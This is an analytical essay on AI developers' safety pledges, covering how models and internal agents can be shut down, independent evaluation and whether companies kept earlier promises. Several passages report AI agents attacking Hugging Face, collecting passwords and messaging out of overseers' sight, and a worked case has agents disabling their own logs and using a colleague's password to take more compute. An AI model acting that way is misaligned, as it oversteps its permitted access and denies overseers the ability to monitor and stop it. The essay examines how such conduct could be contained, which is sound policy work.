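**A training run** is the easiest to stop. The developer adjusts the model's weights over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and saves copies, called checkpoints, at regular intervals because hardware often fails. Engineers can cancel the job and later restart it from the last checkpoint, so they lose little work. The main drawback is that expensive chips sit idle, or go to another project, while competitors carry on.

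Stopping a training run does not necessarily stop the model, because company staff may already be using an earlier checkpoint as an agent. Engineers have to shut down that checkpoint too. In the later stages of training, a model also often practises by writing and running programs, so they have to shut down those practice environments as well.

**Internal agents** are harder to shut down. An agent consists of a model and ordinary software that passes it tasks and carries out its commands. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent can make no new decisions, but any program it has already launched keeps running, and any passwords it has copied still work. To stop the attack on Hugging Face completely, OpenAI would have had to switch off the model, change the passwords its agents had collected, and warn the other services they had entered.

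The decision to shut down agents is also awkward for the engineer who has to make it, because halting them all may interrupt the work of hundreds of colleagues over a fault that turns out to be harmless. A shutdown switch would not have helped OpenAI's security team in early July, because the team had not understood what the agents were doing and saw no reason to stop them.

To shut down a model for customers, a developer withdraws it from its own app and from the interface that other companies' software uses. Cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models, so the developer may need a cloud company to act too. Whether a copy on that company's servers counts as "within their control" for the developer presumably depends on the contract between the two.

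Withdrawing a model suddenly can also cause harm. A hospital that uses it to summarise patients' records needs a warning or a substitute, usually an older model. This is a good argument for including "restrictions" in the clause. If criminals are using the model to write malicious software, the developer might be able to block those requests or suspend those customers without cutting off the hospital.

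Developers cannot recall **downloaded weights**. A developer can stop running the model itself, remove the official download page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove theirs. That would slow the spread of new copies, but existing copies would still work on machines that never contact the developer. The only reliable way to prevent use of an open-weight model is not to release it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

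Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is an example of withdrawing a service from customers. The US order barred only non-Americans, but the Associated Press reported that Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It probably did so because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. A company in Chicago with one Canadian employee, for example, would have been hard to serve lawfully.

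The case shows that a leading developer can withdraw its most advanced models from every customer when it has to. It also shows why finer controls are useful. With a reliable way to check nationality, Anthropic could perhaps have complied with a restriction without a full suspension.

However, this case is poor evidence about loss of control. The administration feared that malicious users would exploit the models' hacking abilities, according to *Les modèles d'IA « dangereux » dotés de capacités de piratage avancées sont inéluctables*. Nobody had reported that the two models were disobeying Anthropic. Turning off a product that works as intended is much easier than stopping an agent that hides what it is doing or has collected passwords.

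The order also covered only access to the models. Anthropic did not have to delete the weights or stop developing the next version, and by 10 November it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a company could halt a training run or its own internal agents.

The Anthropic case also doesn't show that a company would withdraw a model by choice. Anthropic acted under a government order, and the Paris Call contains nothing comparable. A company that voluntarily withdrew its best product would lose customers to competitors with similar models. Many experts thought even the government's order was futile, because other developers would soon offer equally powerful tools.

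### The Seoul promise to stop

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised that in extreme cases they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They did not promise to build any device for carrying out that decision, so "kill switch", the term some news reports used at the time, is inaccurate.

The Seoul commitments have a trigger, which is a risk that stays above the threshold despite the company's safeguards, but they lack the mechanism that the Paris Call provides. The Paris Call has no trigger. As written, the Seoul promise is stronger because it obliges a company to give something up.

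In practice, a developer sets its own threshold and also judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If it gets a worrying result two weeks before a launch, it could decide that one more filter solves the problem, and an outsider would struggle to show that this broke the promise. The Paris promise is easier to test in principle, because a mechanism either stops a model or doesn't, but no outsider has a right to watch the test.

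The White House commitments of 2023 contain no equivalent of either promise. The closest passage, in the administration's fact sheet, records the companies' agreement that they should release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. That might delay a release, but it does not oblige a company to stop training a model or withdraw one from sale, or to be able to do either.

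### Pause rules in the companies' own frameworks

For companies that signed in Seoul, the actual trigger is in their safety frameworks. Three of the largest Paris signatories deal with pausing in quite different ways:

- **OpenAI**, under the April 2025 version of its framework, must halt further development of a model at its Critical threshold until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.
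- **Microsoft** promised in its framework of February 2025 to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, and to wait until better methods were available.
- **Anthropic** used to promise to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Since it rewrote its policy in February 2026, whether it delays has depended partly on what its competitors are doing.

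Microsoft's rule is the broadest because it applies to any risk within the framework, not only to a model that reaches the top threshold, but the word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to Microsoft's judgement. OpenAI's rule is more specific and covers fewer cases. Anthropic's rule is the most explicit about competition, which also makes it the hardest to predict, because an outsider would need to know both how dangerous Anthropic's model is and how Anthropic sees its rivals.

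These rules also depend mostly on what a model can do, and much less on how it behaves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It set no threshold for a model's tendency to undermine safeguards, which it treated as a topic for further research. A model could therefore start deceiving its developer without reaching any threshold that required a pause. Measuring capability makes sense, because a weak model that misbehaves can do only limited damage. But the incidents of summer 2026 involved agents that were both capable and disobedient, and a company would want a rule for that combination.

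### A worked case

Suppose a developer uses agents running on an unreleased model to maintain its own software. An engineer finds that the agents have been turning off the logs of their actions and have used a colleague's password to get more computing power. They have not left the company's network. Three product teams rely on them, and a launch is two weeks away.

Under the White House commitments of 2023, the company doesn't have to do anything. The promises on red-teaming and public reports apply to public releases, and this model is still internal.

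What the Seoul commitments require depends on the company's framework. If the framework sets a threshold for models that evade oversight, the company must assess whether this model has reached it. If measures such as better logging and stricter passwords reduce the risk enough, the agents can keep running. If nothing does, the company must stop developing or deploying the model. The company could argue that internal use isn't deployment, but it would also have to explain why it wasn't developing the model. If the framework covers only weapons and cyberattacks, the Seoul promise probably doesn't apply.

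The Paris Call's clause covers internal use, so the company must already have a way to stop these agents. The engineer can cut off the model, cancel the stolen password and see what is still running. But the managers may decide to keep the agents working until the launch without breaking the company's promise. The company breaks it only if the engineer tries to stop the agents and finds that nobody can, and the public might never hear about that.

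If the company is Anthropic or OpenAI, the White House accord of 2026 also applies. The agents' use of the password may breach the promise that models will not access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord requires the company to fix such problems, but not to pause the model while it does so.

A careful company would combine the Seoul promise to stop in extreme cases with the Paris promise to build the means of stopping. It would decide in advance that tampering with logs is a reason to suspend an agent, give the engineer on duty the authority to do it, and rehearse the procedure. The five companies that signed both texts have at least made both promises. Four others signed only the Paris text, which has no rule for when to stop. Google, Meta and xAI have made only the Seoul promise.

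## How independent is the promised evaluation?

Independent evaluation matters because a company is unlikely to stop a model unless someone finds a problem with it, and its own staff may be under pressure to launch. In the Paris Call, all signatories promise independent evaluation without conditions as part of following national safety standards, but elsewhere in the text developers promise to support it only where appropriate. A company could justify following the weaker promise, and so keep choosing its own evaluators and deciding what they see.

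### The wording on outside testing

| Text | What it promises or demands | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | External as well as internal red-teaming | Only for public releases |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | No new duty to arrange any |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | No company signed |
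| White House accord of 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls | Covers the controls, not whether a model is safe to release |
| Paris Call, all signatories | "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" | Tied to national standards |
| Paris Call, developers | Support for "qualified independent evaluators" | Only where appropriate |

The 2025 Paris declaration contains no promise on testing frontier models.

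In Seoul, companies reaffirmed the White House promise of external red-teaming but added little to it. They agreed to take outside results into account, which a company could do by reading a report it had neither requested nor helped with.

The Call for Control is the strictest text. In the version from the President of the Republic of Finland, evaluators must have "sufficient access to assess risks", so the access required depends on the risk being assessed. For example, an account on the public chatbot is not sufficient for assessing what a company's internal agents are doing.

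### Which Paris clause would a company rely on?

In the text on Government.nl, the signatories' general promise to comply with national safety standards includes third-party evaluation and has no exceptions. Developers then commit to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That sentence uses "appropriate" twice, which suggests hard negotiation over the word.

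A company that wanted to do very little would have a reasonable case under the developers' clause. Lawyers often let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and this clause addresses developers by name. It also refers to existing practices, so a company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that starting now would be inconsistent with its own. "Support" is vague too, and might mean no more than giving researchers free use of a product already on sale.

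The best reply is that both clauses apply, because one covers whether a company complies with a standard and the other covers the evaluation of models in general. Suppose the British government recognised a standard that required an outside body to test every frontier model's hacking ability before release. A signatory would already have promised to comply with that standard, and could hardly call the test inappropriate. But where no authority has recognised a standard, only the weaker clause applies, so the stronger one's effect depends on the nine governments.

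### What makes an evaluation independent?

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and report without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and funding. Evaluators also need to be able to repeat their tests and continue their work over time. A university group may be free to publish its findings, for example, but if its computing credits run out before the next model appears, it can't check whether a problem has gone away.

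#### Who chooses and who pays

The developer usually decides whether to have an audit, unless a law requires one, as Illinois law will from 2028. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases the company controls the terms.

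In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a motive to keep its client happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

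Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund whose administrator would assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they concluded. There is a partial precedent in Britain, where the financial regulator can require a bank to undergo and pay for an expert review.

Evaluators can also be too close to developers without being paid by them. Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An evaluator with friends at a company may go easy on it, while one who already expects a catastrophe may read too much into an ambiguous result.

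Government institutes avoid the problem of payment, but they answer to politicians. The day before the Paris meeting, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House that wanted a launch to go ahead, or wanted to punish a company, could pressure such a body.

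#### What evaluators can see, and for how long

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If they use the public interface, the model may refuse, and they would learn something about its safeguards but little about its knowledge. With a version without safeguards, they can measure what it can do. With the company's internal records, they can also find out whether staff had already noticed the ability and what managers decided to do about it.

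*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published in 2025. Evaluators should at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally should see its internal workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for more access because it reduces false negatives, the dangers that a test misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a still higher standard by including "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit.

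Internal records matter most for failures like the one in the summer of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so nobody testing the company's products from outside could have seen them exchanging messages in May, though an evaluator with access to the logs might have.

Time limits can undermine generous access. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds. An evaluator can run existing tests in three days, but with three weeks it can also investigate a strange result, write a new test and try again. A finding about one version of a model also may not hold for the next. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, which should give them more time.

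#### What evaluators may publish

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

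The companies' position seems to have softened within days. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves a right to check and sign off reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its normal practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may disclose any large cuts to their readers.

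OpenAI's rule has some merit, because readers who know that a company has removed a large part of a report can at least ask why. Anthropic's rule for new firms is more worrying, because a company with the right to sign off a report can also refuse to approve it, and a new firm is least able to argue.

#### Whether findings can delay a release

None of the pledges lets an outside evaluator hold back a model. The Call for Control would at least require tests before release, when managers can still act on the results. The Paris Call's general clause covers a model's whole life, so a company could postpone the evaluation until after launch unless a national standard required otherwise.

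Kalkar and colleagues would not give evaluators a veto either. They want evaluators to report their findings and retest after the company makes corrections, and they would leave regulators and courts to deal with companies that do not act. That division is sensible, because an evaluator that could block a product worth billions would come under heavy pressure from the company and its competitors. But the division works only if a regulator has the power to act on a bad report.

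### Two recent evaluations

The same questions apply to a joint test that government institutes ran in 2025 and to the work that METR, the non-profit that first proposed safety frameworks, has done inside Anthropic since October 2026.

| Question | Joint government test of AI agents | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Governments | Anthropic |
| What could it see or do? | Singapore and the UK led the main testing; Kenya wrote tasks and prepared data | Six staff have access similar to an employee's |
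| How long did it have? | One exercise, with published results | Continuing work, after a year of reviewing risk reports |
| May it publish? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Can it delay a release? | No, the aim was to improve testing methods | Apparently not |

In the joint test, institutes from several countries examined agents for two kinds of risk: leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and cyberattacks. The European Commission, whose AI Office took part, says the aim was to refine how governments test advanced systems. The institutes could choose their subject without relying on a developer's goodwill, but they were not deciding whether any product was safe to sell. Governments can also produce specific findings about named models, as the British institute did when it tested for self-replication.

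METR has much deeper access. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible if METR is free to write that a risk is high but may have to leave out some of the evidence. Readers would then have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

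METR's main weakness on this checklist is that it works at Anthropic by invitation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But six people who use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools depend on it for access, and the Paris Call would not stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, so it has a strong interest in agent safety, and it has no obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic. But it distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so readers might suspect a harsh report of bias against Anthropic.

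### Why do companies limit access?

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training methods and computing power. The security risk is a strong reason not to publish a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a vetted evaluator who works on the company's premises.

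Commercial secrecy is probably the harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to another. They have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But an engineer may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working for two companies would quickly use up a small pool of experts. The ban would also prevent the same person from comparing safety practices at two developers.

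To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as a trade secret. Suppose a company has found a training method that makes its agents much more persistent. The method would be valuable to competitors, but it may also explain why the agents keep looking for a way around an obstacle. One person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

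A more ordinary objection is that giving evaluators access takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and prepare a special version of the model, often in the weeks before a launch, when the same engineers are busiest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* accepts that wider access could strain a company's staff and that evaluators could leak secrets, but it considers leaks unlikely and points to protections that other industries use.

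The evaluators' answer is to ask for more access and offer safeguards in return. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, published conditions for working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field, were among dozens of signatories. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum asked for these terms:

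- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors have
- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

The last condition is a partial answer to the worry that evaluators all think alike.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest ways to protect companies' secrets without letting the companies choose the evidence. Evaluators would pass security checks, sign confidentiality agreements and read sensitive files in a controlled environment that prevented them from copying the files out. They would write down in advance what they needed and why. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

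They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result of an evaluation. If evaluators must choose between pass and fail, a company can improve its chances by withholding evidence that would have led to a fail. Letting evaluators report that they were unable to judge makes the withholding visible. Allowing this result would not weaken a company's security, and the Paris signatories could adopt it without waiting for a law.

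More access or independence will not help much if the tests are poor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### A standard format and a shared repository

The Paris signatories did not design the standard format for publishing results or name anyone to run the shared repository. They agreed to publish findings from "our evaluations" without specifying whether this includes evaluations by outsiders. If the phrase means only the signatories' own tests, the promise would not cover METR's reports on Anthropic.

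Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for evaluation records outlines a useful format. Each record would identify the system's version and purpose, where and by whom it is used, and which safeguards were in place. It would also state what the evaluators did not examine and how that limits their conclusion. Without these details, a reader could easily take a good result for one version, tested with all its filters on, as evidence that a later version is safe with its filters off.

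They would also give the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publish a short statement of the tests, conclusions and limits. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous figures from many evaluations, which could reveal a failure common to several models. Such a rule would make it harder for the Paris signatories to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it "sensitive".

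Developers could train their models on the questions in a public repository of tests, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then show only that a model had seen the answers. The repository could avoid this by explaining how each test works and publishing a few example questions while evaluators keep the rest private. It could also hold old tests that nobody uses for decisions any more.

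### The international network

The Paris signatories hope that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, will make results easier to compare. They gave it no new tasks, money or right to examine a model.

The network has ten member institutes and has published three joint tests. The first two accompanied meetings in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and the third was the test of agents. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in all three. They distinguished authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models).

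In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, started by annotating data. By the third test it was writing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translating material into Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU's AI Office had roughly the opposite role, running tests that others had designed.

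This division of labour is efficient, and it does not prove that Kenya is unable to run the tests alone. But a country that only contributes tasks cannot easily repeat a test when it doubts the result, or test the next model if its partners lose interest. Adan and colleagues found the same problem in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, where teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

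Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call but does not belong to the network, and Kenya belongs to the network but did not sign. A public repository would let both read other countries' results. To check those results, they would also need computing power and access to the models, with a promise that both would last beyond one project. The Call for Control came closer to addressing these needs by demanding scientific capacity in every region.

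## Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Companies kept some of their promises, most often the ones they could keep by publishing a document. At the end of 2024, there was public evidence that the companies that made the White House commitments had done about half of what they promised. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, but several have since weakened theirs. The White House set up no way to monitor its commitments, so the evidence comes mainly from academics and non-profits who compared the pledges with the companies' own documents.

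### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the eight promises. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions, on secure storage, insider threats and staff access.

A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it was doing what it had promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

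The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 out of 30 points). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Three other companies in the study later signed the Paris Call: Anthropic (80%), Microsoft (73%) and Cohere (43%).

Anthropic's 24 points show how the scoring worked.

| Promise | Average of all 16 | Anthropic | Reason for Anthropic's score |
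|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default, because Anthropic made no models that produce audio or images |
| Public reports | 64% | 7 of 7 | Its reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered every topic |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 2 of 4 | Points for safety research and child protection, but not for privacy or for empowering its trust and safety team |
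| Information sharing | 53% | 4 of 4 | It belonged to an industry forum and gave a US government institute access to new models |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 3 of 3 | It described internal tests and work with outside biosecurity experts |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 of 3 | Its courses taught people to use Claude but were not aimed at students or workers |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 2 of 2 | It paid people to find ways around its safeguards |
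| Protection of model weights | 23% | 2 of 3 | It described security controls and an insider risk programme, but no specific limit on who could reach the weights |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%, which is about the same as Google's score.

The same default explains much of the 92% average for marking content, since half of the companies made no models of that kind. But the eight that did still averaged about 84%, more than for any other promise. Most of them belong to a coalition that developed a shared technical standard for labelling images and recordings, so each company had less to work out alone.

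Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 17%. The two figures differ only because Palantir has full marks in one version of the results and none in the other. On either figure, most companies had published nothing to show that they were keeping this promise.

### What public evidence cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company kept a promise, though the company may still have kept it. Companies promised to publish reports on their models, but not to publish evidence that they were keeping their other commitments. A company with excellent security for its model weights may not disclose it because the details would help a thief. Adobe tested its image generator internally but got no point for those tests because it had not made clear which risks they covered.

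A point does not prove good practice either. The researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves and could not check, for instance, whether Anthropic's insider risk programme would catch anyone. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

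The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so a company that had been testing its models for years earned the same point as one that started because of the pledge.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework?

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline at the Paris summit. At most twelve companies were therefore on time, and xAI's framework was still a draft. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined only days before the summit.

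The Midas Project, a watchdog, was stricter because it looked at every part of the promise. According to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short in some respect.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026. METR's online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed the other eight in December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats all eight as having failed to honour their commitment.

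Some of the twelve frameworks also lack things that the companies promised in Seoul. In METR's comparison of December 2025, the frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Magic had conditions for halting development but not deployment. The other six companies, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all three elements. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the central parts of the Seoul promise.

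### How did reviewers rate the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. The researchers work at SaferAI, and one of them, Henry Papadatos, later signed the Canadian version of the Paris Call.

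In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral AI an F. The experts often could not tell who had the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's names no clear decision-maker.

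These grades involve more personal judgement than Wang and colleagues' scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have graded every company higher, but it would almost certainly still have found no framework at Mistral AI and no one at xAI with clear authority to halt a release.

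### What happens when companies revise their frameworks?

Companies promised in Seoul to be open about revisions to their frameworks. To test whether they are, Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and compared the actual changes with each company's own account of them.

Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under a strict standard, the companies' accounts did not properly identify 64% of the material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. This standard counts an account as inadequate if it mentions the topic of a change but not its direction. Under a looser standard, the accounts did not properly identify 30% of the material changes.

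These figures have limits. An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu checked about a third of the results individually, and no second person coded them independently. Removing a commitment can also be reasonable, for example if a better test has replaced the one it named, but a company has little excuse for leaving the removal out of its changelog.

Companies differ greatly in how well they explain changes to their policies. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy with each revision of its main policy, so readers can see every change. xAI has published five versions of its framework without explaining what changed between them. On that evidence, xAI has broken its Seoul promise to explain its revisions.

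### Three disputed cases

**Anthropic's pause commitment.** On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
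- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

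Anthropic changed its rule before the rule required a pause, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. It also explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But its Seoul promise to stop in extreme cases has no exception for when competitors carry on, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with that.

Critics disagree about how much harm this did. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic had largely given up hard limits, but that changing the policy openly was better than silently breaching it later. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and requires outside review of them in some circumstances, so readers will know more about its decisions even though the policy restricts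 those decisions less.

Anthropic was not alone. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments but has published no safety framework, and it came last overall in the Future of Life Institute's index. It told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers can fine-tune an open-weight model and build in the controls they need. The company considers it risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

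This is a fair objection to some of the grades, because a test of a bare model may reveal little about a customer's finished product. But it does not explain why Mistral AI has not published a framework. Meta published its framework while it was releasing its own models openly. Mistral AI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework that the European Commission's AI Office can see. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot read, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

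Meta said that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations fulfilled its White House promise to share information. Wang and colleagues rejected this because the companies had made a separate promise to publish reports. They counted only information that went beyond what was already public. They still gave Meta three of the four points, mainly because it had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association where developers exchange information about risks.

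More precise wording would have avoided this dispute. Meta's interpretation is convenient for Meta but not absurd, since the companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments, and governments can read a public report. Wang and colleagues' interpretation fits the whole list better, because under Meta's, one document would satisfy two promises.

### Did the pledges change what companies did?

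The best evidence that companies kept their promises is the spread of safety frameworks. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025. Companies such as G42 and Naver published rules on catastrophic risk even though they had no obvious commercial reason to. The total also stopped rising after the deadline passed, which suggests the deadline mattered.

A comparison of three Chinese companies suggests the opposite. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. None of the three has published a framework, so signing made no visible difference. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but there is no better comparison in the West, where almost every leading developer signed.

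New testing agreements are weaker evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models, which fits their White House promise to work towards sharing information with governments. But the other 14 companies had made the same promise, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had shared non-public information about their models with the government in this way. The pledge alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made these agreements.

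Anthropic says its own policy, which is older than the Seoul commitments, led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the filters exist, and it put the stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025. A specific public rule can help staff get time and money for safety from their managers.

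Sceptics reply that firms would have done most of this anyway. The seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they had to do to sell the models, but only five published the results of their safety evaluations.

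Another sceptical argument is that companies keep promises only while doing so is cheap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens commitments, because a rival that spends less on safety can undercut a company that spends more. Anthropic's account of revising its policy supports this. It had implemented its existing safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it changed the policy before reaching levels at which the costs might be far higher.

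The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines for complying with laws in the EU and the United States, so companies may have improved them to satisfy regulators rather than to keep their promises from Seoul.

The Seoul deadline probably got several companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. There is much less evidence that a pledge has led any company to make a large sacrifice. Anthropic made an expensive decision in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, but no pledge clearly required this.

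### Which Paris promises are companies most likely to keep?

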